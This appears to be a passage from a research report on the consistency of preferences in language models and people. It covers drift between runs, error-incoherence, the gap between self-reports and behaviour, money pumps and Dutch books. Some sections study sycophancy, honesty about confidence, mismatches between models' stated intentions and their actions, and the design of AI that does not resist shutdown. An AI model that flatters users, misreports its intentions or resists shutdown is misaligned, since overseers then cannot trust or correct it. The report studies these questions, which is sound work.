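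For the Claude and Gemini chatbots, two scores for the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Across all five configurations, scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the list, which was the same in both runs on a given day but changed between days. If that is right, the increase is a failure of invariance. Extending the gap from one day to 25 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot.

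Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service on 27 September:

| Mistral's scores for presidential actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Average size of a score, ignoring its sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |

The chatbot became more repeatable when its judgments shifted. Part of this gain probably came from its milder scores, which leave less room for two runs to differ. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that evidence of a model's reliability is no longer valid once a new version replaces it. In this case, there was little sign of the version change beyond a renamed menu option.

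Drift can also be temporary. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores at both effort settings. It then returned to its usual level for the rest of the month, so comparing only the first and last days would have missed this.

### Stable cycles and stable biases

A stability test compares an agent's preferences with its own earlier ones, so an agent can pass it while keeping the same fault for years, such as a cycle, a position bias or a preferential gap.

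Some position effects in real models have lasted for at least several weeks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes shopping experiments run in early August 2025 and repeated in late September. The effects of a product's position on the page hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of answers that are repeatable but depend on the wording. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. The contrast between the two answers is 0 when they express the same judgment and −1 when the model always answers "no" to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning switched off. At that score, two runs of the same question must agree at least 91% of the time on average. Repeating either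 question would therefore make the model seem to have a settled view, but the two views would contradict each other.

### Variance as a share of error

Hägele and colleagues studied variation between runs on tasks with a correct or intended answer. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define **error-incoherence** as total variance divided by total error across a set of questions. It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if all of it comes from variance.

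They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on four kinds of task:

- science questions from the GPQA exam and general questions from MMLU;
- software repairs from SWE-bench, which checks a model's code with automated tests;
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected;
- a mathematical task, for which they trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a function.

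For the first three, there are at least 30 answers per question. On the exams, these came from ten sets of worked examples with three runs each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as noise between identical runs. On the software and safety tasks, the answers came from repeating the same prompt.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on all four kinds of task. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short runs of the same question. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half of the runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer in the runs where it is already unsure. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget themselves, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model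 except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because averaging E answers divides the variance by E.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest MMLU questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose with size. The researchers call this last trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. In the mathematical task, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance.

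Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the second group judged how well an entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals, which is different from the share of its errors due to variance.

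### What the variance share measures

A model can vary less than another and still have higher error-incoherence:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model Y | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Suppose these results come from software tests, which a model either passes or fails. The probability that two runs differ on a test is then twice the variance, so two runs of model X differ on 20% of the tests and two runs of model Y on 12%. Model Y is more accurate and more repeatable, but it scores as more incoherent because its bias is so small.

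Hägele and colleagues chose a relative measure to separate the type of error from the error rate, so that they could compare models with very different accuracy, but the separation is incomplete. If a model passes a test with probability r, its error is 1 − r and its variance is r(1 − r), so its error-incoherence on that test is also r. A model that passes 3 runs out of 30 scores 0.10 and one that passes 27 scores 0.90, although their answers are equally variable.

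This may help explain the results on model size. A model that improves on a hard question goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding, which raises the variance share. On easy questions, improvement removes occasional mistakes, so the remaining mistakes are mostly on questions the model always gets wrong. This explanation is only approximate for the exam results, which use a different formula based on the logarithms of probabilities.

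*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objects that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, accepts the point about the broken model. He replies that the measure describes the errors that remain, not how often they occur, and that a powerful model that pursues no consistent goal when it occasionally fails would be less worrying than one that does. This is a reasonable argument for studying the share of error that comes from variance, but a weak one for calling it coherence. In the discussion below the critique, another author suggests "cross-sample error-consistency", which is a more accurate name.

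The measure also requires a correct answer, because bias can't be calculated without one. Suppose the three tickets stood for cities, and the question was which has more people. With the same choice probabilities, the wavering agent's error-incoherence would be 0.73 if the true order were A, B, C, but 0.26 if it were C, B, A. A choice between a concert and a play may have no correct answer. On open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues therefore reported only how much the answers varied.

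The measure also cannot detect cycles. An agent that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A makes one consistent error if the true order is A, B, C. Its error-incoherence is 0, while the wavering agent, whose majority relation is transitive, scores 0.73.

Other measures of consistency show different trends. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that a model's wrong answers to a question often converge on a single answer, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in those built for reasoning. A model with this tendency can still have high error-incoherence. For example, if it gives the correct answer in half its runs and the same wrong answer in the other half, its answers vary a great deal overall even though its wrong answers are identical.

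*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' probability estimates obey the law of total probability, which requires the estimate for an event to equal the weighted average of the estimates for that event in each possible case. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and wordings that prompted more reasoning made no clear difference to coherence. The link between long reasoning and incoherence may therefore hold only when incoherence means variance in errors.

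### What models report and what they do

Stable answers to a questionnaire don't guarantee stable behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards specific behaviours, then tested those behaviours. They ran the test either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one with no record of it.

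The tests covered honesty about confidence, sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), risk-taking in a card game, and implicit bias in sorting words. Each model ran under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. The table gives average correlations across these combinations.

| Task | Self-reports in the two conditions | Behaviour in the two conditions | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations |
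|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 | −0.59 | −0.66 |

With the tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. On individual tasks, the link disappeared for sycophancy, mostly remained for honesty, and was weak from the start in the card game. For implicit bias it stayed negative, meaning that models showed more bias when they reported a stronger intention to avoid it. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the self-reports as highly consistent on all four tasks, but the card game's consistency of 0.23 is low.

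Noise can't explain all of the change in sycophancy, because noise pulls a correlation towards zero, and Qwen 235B's sycophancy in one condition had a correlation of −0.96 with its sycophancy in the other. The questionnaire seems to have changed what the model did next. If so, the model failed the test of invariance, because the questionnaire was part of the context. The study varied the conversation but not the date, so testing stability over time would require repeating the same conversation later.

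Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent in three quarters of the model-task combinations. It did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it.

### Consistency in human annotators

The same distinctions matter for the people whose ratings developers use to train chatbots. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether these ratings express real preferences before combining them. They propose four tests:

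| Type of consistency | What the annotator rates | Related criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at different times | Repeatability and stability over time |
| Framing | Items with the same meaning but different wording | Invariance |
| Order | The same items in a different order | Invariance |
| Cross-item | Different items that involve the same value | None of the five |

An annotator could pass all four and still have cyclic preferences, because none of the tests compares three options in pairs.

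One annotator rated the same exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers help. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the annotator had no real preference about it. That is plausible for a greeting, but with only one rating per occasion, we can't distinguish noise from a change of mind. Asking twice on each occasion would help, although people may remember their first answer and repeat it. A language model can be asked again with no memory of its first answer.

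One annotator rated the harmfulness of two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0, although they meant much the same. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons of equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers attribute such differences to wording. However, nobody in the data set rated an identical request twice, so some of the differences may be noise that would appear even if the wording stayed the same.

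Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve models trained on the data. They also point out that consistency checks miss differences in interpretation. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every test while rating something other than what the developer intended.

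## Cyclic or incomplete preferences that cannot be exploited

An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing if it refuses every offer. Other trading rules protect the agent but still let it trade, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could follow these rules.

### The standard money pump

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, retells the first published example of a money pump, from 1955. A man prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. His head of department charges him $25 for each change of contract and can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

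Suppose an agent prefers a concert ticket (A) to a play ticket (B), the play ticket to a football ticket (C), and the football ticket to the concert ticket. The agent starts with the concert ticket and $10, and a trader charges $1 per swap.

| Offer | The agent holds | The trader offers | Why the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $10 | C and $9 | It prefers C to A |
| 2 | C and $9 | B and $8 | It prefers B to C |
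| 3 | B and $8 | A and $7 | It prefers A to B |

The agent ends up with its original ticket and $3 less. The trader doesn't have to be malicious. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, imagines a kindly old man who wants his customers to have the ice cream they prefer and charges only a token fee. A customer with cyclic preferences would still lose money and gain nothing.

Besides unchanging preferences, the pump relies on three premises about the agent:

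- It looks only one step ahead, treating each offer as if it were the last.
- It forgets past trades, so what it used to hold has no effect on its choice.
- It will pay to swap, because each preference is strong enough to outweigh the fee.

An agent could deny the last premise by saying that it prefers C to A by less than a dollar. The trader can then charge a cent. If even the smallest coin is too much, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, suggests charging a small chance of losing that coin. The agent's loss is then no longer certain, but the trader still risks nothing. To avoid every version of this trade, the agent would have to refuse to give up anything for a ticket it prefers.

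### Foresight, memory and lotteries

Now suppose that a refusal ends the trading and that the agent knows all three offers in advance. The agent can then use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there.

At the third offer, the agent would swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and $7, while refusing would leave it with C and $9. It prefers C to A and would have more money, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leaves it with C and $9, which it prefers to A and $10, so it swaps once and stops.

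*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) shows that this result holds for cycles of any length. An agent with foresight accepts a swap only if it prefers the eventual result to what it started with, so it never pays to end up back where it started. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson agree that a convincing money pump has to work against an agent that knows the trader's plan, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, whatever their preferences.

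An agent can also avoid the money pump by remembering what it has held. Suppose the agent still looks only one step ahead, but refuses any trade that would return it to goods it once held with more money. It accepts the first two offers and keeps B and $8, refusing the third because it would get A back with less than the $10 it used to have. By the definition in this report, nobody has exploited it, since it holds a different ticket. But it prefers A to B, so it would rather have its original ticket and the $2 it paid. The agent with foresight, by contrast, ends up with something it prefers to what it had.

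A third escape is to choose a lottery over the tickets. Peter Fishburn, a decision theorist, developed a theory in which a number φ measures how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. The numbers are skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(B,A) = −φ(A,B). For the cyclic agent, let

φ(A,B) = φ(B,C) = φ(C,A) = 1

and let the reverse comparisons equal −1. The value of one lottery against another is the average of φ over all pairs of results, weighted by their probabilities. Equal chances of A, B and C have a value against A of

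⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0

and the same holds against B and C. The value against any mixture of the three is therefore also 0, so the agent doesn't prefer any ticket or lottery to this one. Economists call such a lottery maximal.

No other lottery over these tickets is maximal. If the chances of A, B and C are a, b and c, the lottery's values against A, B and C are c − b, a − c and b − a. These add up to zero, so unless a, b and c are equal, at least one value is negative, and the agent prefers the corresponding ticket to the lottery. The maximal lottery has different chances if some preferences are stronger than others. For example, if φ(C,A) is 2 instead of 1, it gives A and C a quarter each and B a half.

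An agent that holds the maximal lottery has no reason to pay for a swap, but this protects it only until the draw. After the draw, it holds an ordinary ticket and prefers one of the others to it. Also, an agent that holds A has no reason to pay for the lottery, because the lottery's value against A is 0.

### Pumps that work against foresight

Rabinowicz found that a trader can defeat foresight by being persistent. There are again three rounds, but if the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round. Only the total number of swaps then affects the result:

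| Swaps | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A and $10 |
| 1 | C and $9 |
| 2 | B and $8 |
| 3 | A and $7 |

The agent prefers each result to the one above it. In the last round it will therefore accept whatever the trader offers. It knows this in the second round, where accepting leads to one more swap in total than refusing, so it accepts then too. In the first round, accepting leads to three swaps and refusing leads to two. The agent prefers A and $7 to B and $8, so it accepts. It pays $3 to get back to A, although it knew the whole plan and could have kept A for free by refusing every time.

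With two rounds, the same reasoning leaves the agent with B and $8. With four, the agent ends with C and $6. The trader can bring the agent back to A only if the number of rounds is a multiple of three and the agent knows when the trading will stop.

Gustafsson points out a weakness in this pump. To decide in the first round, the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing, but by its own reasoning refusing would be a mistake. Having made that mistake, it may have good reason to expect that it would make another, and if it expects certain further mistakes, it can avoid the pump.

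To avoid this problem, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz developed a pump in which the agent pays at the start. The agent holds A, and accepting any of these offers ends the trading:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The agent would take C at the third offer, so at the second it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B and $10. The agent prefers A and $9, so it pays a dollar for A, a ticket it already has but would otherwise give up.

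Here the agent only has to trust itself as long as it hasn't made a mistake. If it reached the third offer without making one, it would take C, which would make its refusal of B at the second offer a mistake. So it can reach the third offer only after a mistake. By the same reasoning, it can reach the second offer only if it was wrong to refuse the first.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a defence called self-regulation. The agent avoids, where it can, any choice that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list of possible outcomes. It would never pick A and $9 from a list that includes A and $10, so it refuses to pay at the start.

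Gustafsson replies that the argument for paying still applies to this agent. He also describes a money pump that works even with self-regulation. The agent holds a lottery with equal chances of A, B and C. It can pay $1 to keep the lottery and be rid of the trader. If it refuses, the trader waits for the draw and then offers to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B, for $2. The agent prefers the replacement in every case, even after the fee. Refusing would therefore leave it with the same chances of A, B and C but $2 poorer, so it pays the $1. Self-regulation can't help, because the agent would not have picked either the $1 loss or the $2 loss from the full list of options.

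This is the same lottery that no option beat in Fishburn's theory, so a maximal lottery doesn't protect an agent from a trader who can come back after the draw. The pump also makes two plausible ways of comparing gambles conflict. Whatever ticket the agent draws, it would rather pay $2 and swap, which suggests that swapping is the better policy. But keeping the ticket gives the agent the same chances of the same tickets without paying $2.

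| Pump | What the agent must be like, besides being willing to pay | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Looks one step ahead and ignores past trades | Foresight, memory or a firm plan |
| Repeated offers | Looks ahead, ignores past trades and trusts itself even after a mistake | Memory, a firm plan or an expectation of further mistakes |
| Payment at the start | Looks ahead, ignores past refusals and trusts itself until it makes a mistake | Self-regulation or a firm plan |
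| Lottery | The same, and prefers equal chances with more money to equal chances with less | A firm plan |

### Sticking to a plan

The last three pumps rely on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the assumption that only the options still open matter at each offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this assumption. In his sense, a resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and follows it, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. If the cyclic agent were resolute, it could plan to refuse every offer, do so, and keep A and its $10.

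Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might do this, and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

| Account | How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers to deviate | Choosing against everything you care about at that moment is irrational |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to give up the cycle to be safe, the argument against the cycle has succeeded |
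| Constraint | It makes itself unable to deviate | This adds an option that the original pump doesn't contain |
| Second-order | It has a further preference for being steadfast | Its overall preferences should already include this one |
| Fine-grained | It treats "A, as planned" as a different outcome from "A" | Once the reasons for a plan have gone, caring about the plan for its own sake is irrational |
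| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | The cyclic agent does prefer to deviate, so this doesn't stop the payment at the start |

The objection to the fine-grained account is the most debatable. People do care about keeping their resolutions and about not being cheated, and this isn't obviously irrational. Gustafsson replies that a lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost. He also has to limit how finely an agent may divide up outcomes, because otherwise any cycle would disappear if the options were described in enough detail. He therefore counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Whether this limit is justified depends on what rationality requires, which is the point in dispute.

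Rabinowicz has a more favourable view of resolute choice. He rejects the objection that it changes the decision problem, because a resolute agent still has to decide at every step whether to carry on. He considers this self-control useful but not a requirement of rationality. He also notes that a resolute agent needs something to aim for. He calls a cycle benign if the agent can still find an acceptable choice among all the options in it, and vicious if it can't, in which case the agent has no justified plan to follow.

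Most of Gustafsson's objections concern whether a resolute agent is rational, not whether cyclic preferences imply exploitability. The counter-preferential agent still prefers C to A, and would say so if asked, but it refuses the swap and keeps its money. Gustafsson considers a similar defence of self-regulation, that irrational agents who follow it still avoid exploitation, and calls it irrelevant to his concern. But it is relevant to the independence of the criteria, because an agent with cyclic preferences who avoids exploitation is a counterexample even if the agent is irrational.

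In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and a further requirement, maximal opportunism. They show more generally that behaviour can meet both without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive choices that follow an ordering, they have to add two more conditions to maximal opportunism.

### Avoiding a certain loss and getting the best option

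An agent that avoids a certain loss may still end up with something it ranks below another option it could have had. In the standard pump, four results are possible, and the agent prefers another available result to each of them:

| Trading rule | Final result | Certain loss? | An available result that the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | A and $7 | Yes | A and $10 |
| Uses foresight | C and $9 | No | B and $8 |
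| Won't take back goods it held with more money | B and $8 | No | A and $10 |
| Refuses every offer | A and $10 | No | C and $9 |

This problem arises even without a trader. The agent prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, so if it picks one of the three tickets from a table, it will prefer another to the one it picked. Foresight and planning don't help, because the agent makes only one choice. It can avoid the problem only if a lottery is also available. Levy reports that Gustafsson based a new argument on this problem in 2013.

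Levy objects that an agent's preferences between pairs of options need not determine what it prefers when it has three. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home instead of climbing would seem cowardly. But he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. Given all three options, he can happily choose Rome, since that would seem cultured rather than cowardly.

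Maurice's preferences may not be cyclic, because "staying at home out of cowardice" and "staying at home" are arguably different options. Levy accepts that this defence can't apply to every cycle, because then no preferences would count as cyclic. But he argues that even an agent with a genuine cycle could use a separate rule, such as picking at random, when it has three options, and be satisfied with the result.

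This works only if we stop using the agent's pairwise preferences to judge its choice. If it picks A when C is also available, it still prefers C to A when comparing just those two. Levy's argument shows that the agent may not regret its choice, but doesn't change that preference.

### The pump against incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences create a similar risk without any cycle. Suppose another agent prefers A to A−, which is the same concert ticket and a dollar less. It has a preferential gap between the play (B) and both A and A−. A trader offers B for A, and then A− for B. The agent's preferences permit both swaps, but if it makes them, it ends with A− when it could have kept A.

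Unlike the cyclic agent, this one has no preference for accepting the trades. If it tosses a coin at each offer and a refusal ends the trading, it ends with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. If the trader instead repeats each offer until the agent accepts, up to ten offers in total, the agent ends with A− about 99% of the time.

Gustafsson argues that a cautious agent would refuse the first swap. Accepting it might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A. But this caution makes the agent vulnerable to another pump. The agent again holds A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

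1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B, free of charge.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

At the fourth offer the agent might accept or refuse, because it has a gap between A and B minus $1. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting B minus $1 instead of B, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B. A cautious agent would accept the third offer. At the second offer it would then be choosing between A minus $2 and B, and because it has a gap there too, it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1, and again can't lead to anything better. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep a ticket it already has.

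Under a rule proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. This blocks both pumps. An agent that has given up A for B won't then accept A−. In the sequence of four offers, the rule excludes the fourth because the agent has already turned down the chance to get B for free, and the second because it has turned down a fee of only $1. Refusing the first offer then leads to A or B without a fee. Neither is worse than A minus a dollar, and A is better, so a cautious agent would now refuse.

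Following the rule never requires this agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the rule excluded X because the agent had turned down something better, W, and the only other option, Y, was worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than W, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken W.

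The argument fails for cyclic preferences. The cyclic agent gives up A for C, and the trader then offers B. Thornley's rule excludes B because B is worse than A, so the agent has to keep C against its own preference for B.

Gustafsson would object that the agent's history is irrelevant, because once B is no longer available, the fact that it was better than B minus a dollar is no reason to refuse B minus a dollar. He raises this objection to the conservative account of planning, and acknowledges that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to follow that account.

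The objection is weaker here than it was for cycles. An agent with a preferential gap between two options still has to choose, and its preferences don't determine which to pick. Those preferences give it no more reason to toss a coin than to consult its history, and consulting its history saves it money. Even if rationality doesn't require the rule, an agent that follows it has incomplete preferences and can't be exploited by these money pumps.

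### Keeping what you have

A simpler protection is to swap only for something you strictly prefer. The agent in the previous example would then keep A when offered B, and so would never end up with A−. Economists call this status quo maintenance, and usually explain it by assuming that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as a set of different agents, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better off. Mandler proposes explaining the behaviour with incomplete preferences that don't change.

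Status quo maintenance can make transitive preferences look cyclic. Suppose an agent chooses A over A−, but keeps A− when a trader offers B, and keeps B when a trader offers A. An observer who ignored what the agent already held would record A over A−, A− over B, and B over A. But nobody can use these choices to take the agent's money, because it only switches to options it prefers. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) treats this kind of intransitivity as rational. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, also defends status quo maintenance as a reasonable rule of thumb for agents that can't compare the value of some options.

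The cost is that the agent can miss out on gains. Suppose it consists of two selves, like the agents in Hara and colleagues' theory, and swaps only if both agree. A coin toss decides which of two swaps the trader will offer:

| | Effect on self 1 | Effect on self 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +3 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +3 |
| Average if the agent accepts either swap | +1 | +1 |

The selves disagree about each swap, so the agent refuses both swaps and gains nothing. But before the toss, both selves would have preferred a plan to accept whichever swap came up.

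Missed gains of this kind help explain why some researchers have changed their minds about incomplete preferences. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once argued that an agent need not be exploitable if it prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell), he retracts this and says that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy.

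Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that incomplete preferences don't make an agent exploitable if it has the right rule for choosing. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers whole plans and picks any that is acceptable now and that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. In the coin example, the agent would not plan to refuse both swaps, because accepting either is better for both selves.

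Petersen proves that an agent with foresight that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proof allows incomplete preferences but not cycles, even those with only one strict preference and indifference everywhere else. Petersen also shows that without the part of the rule about earlier points, backward induction doesn't guarantee the same protection.

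In a comment on the article, Wentworth objects that the agent settles on a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that picking an option doesn't show a preference for it. An agent with a gap between B and A, and also between B and a slightly better version of A, might pick B when all three are available and the better version of A when offered the same choice again. The article gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but its choice was still arbitrary.

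The agent's past choices can still restrict it when unforeseen options appear, because it may already have turned down something better. Petersen shows that this effect is limited if the agent can rank options within groups but not across them. It can then always choose between the best options from the different groups. For the agent that ranks health outcomes and artworks separately, those are the best health outcome and the best artwork.

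Wentworth's objection matters for Petersen and Thornley's goal of designing AI systems that don't try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, because that goal depends on how a system behaves after it has chosen a plan. The objection doesn't affect the narrower point that an agent can have a preferential gap and avoid every sure loss.

### Does escaping the pump vindicate a cycle?

Levy describes a common view on which an agent's vulnerability to a money pump is "indicative, not constitutive" of its irrationality. On this view, the loss is only a symptom of a fault in the preferences. An agent that avoids the loss by refusing all offers still has cyclic preferences. Gustafsson similarly holds that an agent's rationality can't depend on whether it happens to meet a trader. If this is right, being unexploitable doesn't show that cyclic preferences are rational.

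But if the loss is only a symptom, critics of cyclic preferences still have to identify the fault, and Rabinowicz doubts that a money pump can reveal it. He describes a couple who share their property but trade separately. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. A trader can get the wife to swap A for C, the husband to swap C for B, and the wife to swap B for A, charging a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational choice, yet together they lose money. Rabinowicz thinks that one person's decisions at different times can be related in the same way.

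A weakness of the comparison is that the couple lose money because they disagree. Gustafsson points out that the agent in his pumps has the same preferences throughout and knows what it has already done, so it should have no trouble coordinating with itself. If it still can't keep A without paying, its cyclic preferences are the most likely cause.

Even so, an agent may have good grounds for the preferences that make up a cycle. Someone who compares the three boxes of Christmas balls two at a time prefers one box in each pair because one of its balls is better and the others tie. Rabinowicz argues that we should judge preferences by such grounds as well as by their consequences. These grounds support each pairwise preference but don't determine which box to take when all three are on offer, so anyone who defends the cycle needs a further rule for that choice.

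## Transitive preferences that can be exploited

An agent can lose money to a trader even if its ranking has no cycles. Agents with cyclic preferences can protect their money by planning, remembering their trades or refusing offers.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose an agent will pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells the agent both bets, the agent pays $1.20 and gets back $1, because exactly one of the bets pays out. The agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

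The agent ranks single bets transitively because it gives each bet a price, and prices can't form a cycle. Its mistake is that the probabilities behind its prices for rain and no rain add up to 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists additivity among the axioms of probability. Additivity means that if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Exactly one of rain and no rain must happen, so their probabilities have to add up to 1.

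An agent can also be exploited if its prices are too low. If it will sell both bets at $0.40 each, the bookmaker buys them for $0.80 and collects $1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent that buys and sells at its stated probabilities is open to a Dutch book if and only if no probability distribution fits those probabilities. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test language models, since the test doesn't require knowing what actually happened.

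The loss depends on what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, the assumption that an agent that should pay X for one bet and Y for another should pay X + Y for both. An agent that considered everything it held could reject this. Once it has the rain bet, which it values at $0.60, adding the other bet guarantees it $1. The second bet is then worth only $0.40 to it, so it would pay $1 in total and lose nothing.

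### Dutch books against language models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. Four ranges and their combinations made 14 events, and the models forecast each one in a separate session. The paper then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee. For the rain agent this profit is $0.10, because the bookmaker makes $0.20 on two $1 bets.

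The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, would have lost about $0.002 per dollar on average. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost $0.199, about twice as much as the rain agent. Ranking the 14 bets by stated probability gives a transitive order for every model, so a transitivity test on single bets would not have detected this incoherence.

In one case, GPT-OSS gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A trader could buy the bets on the two separate ranges and sell the bet on the combined range, for a guaranteed profit of about $0.033 on three $1 bets.

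Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce, so the model could make its prices consistent when it saw all the bets together. Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts less coherent. One of the largest increases in incoherence came from adding that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Each remark accompanied all 14 questions, so the increase did not come from combining answers given under different framings.

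The models placed no bets, so these losses assume that they would trade at their stated probabilities. The size of the loss also depends on the measure used. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a hypothetical trader who corrects the forecasts and earns the improvement in their score. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, changing both of the rain agent's probabilities to 0.5 earns the trader log(0.25/0.24), or about 0.04, whether or not it rains.

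Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, describes how incoherent forecasts could arise from a model whose internal probabilities are coherent. Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views of how likely they are:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
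| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
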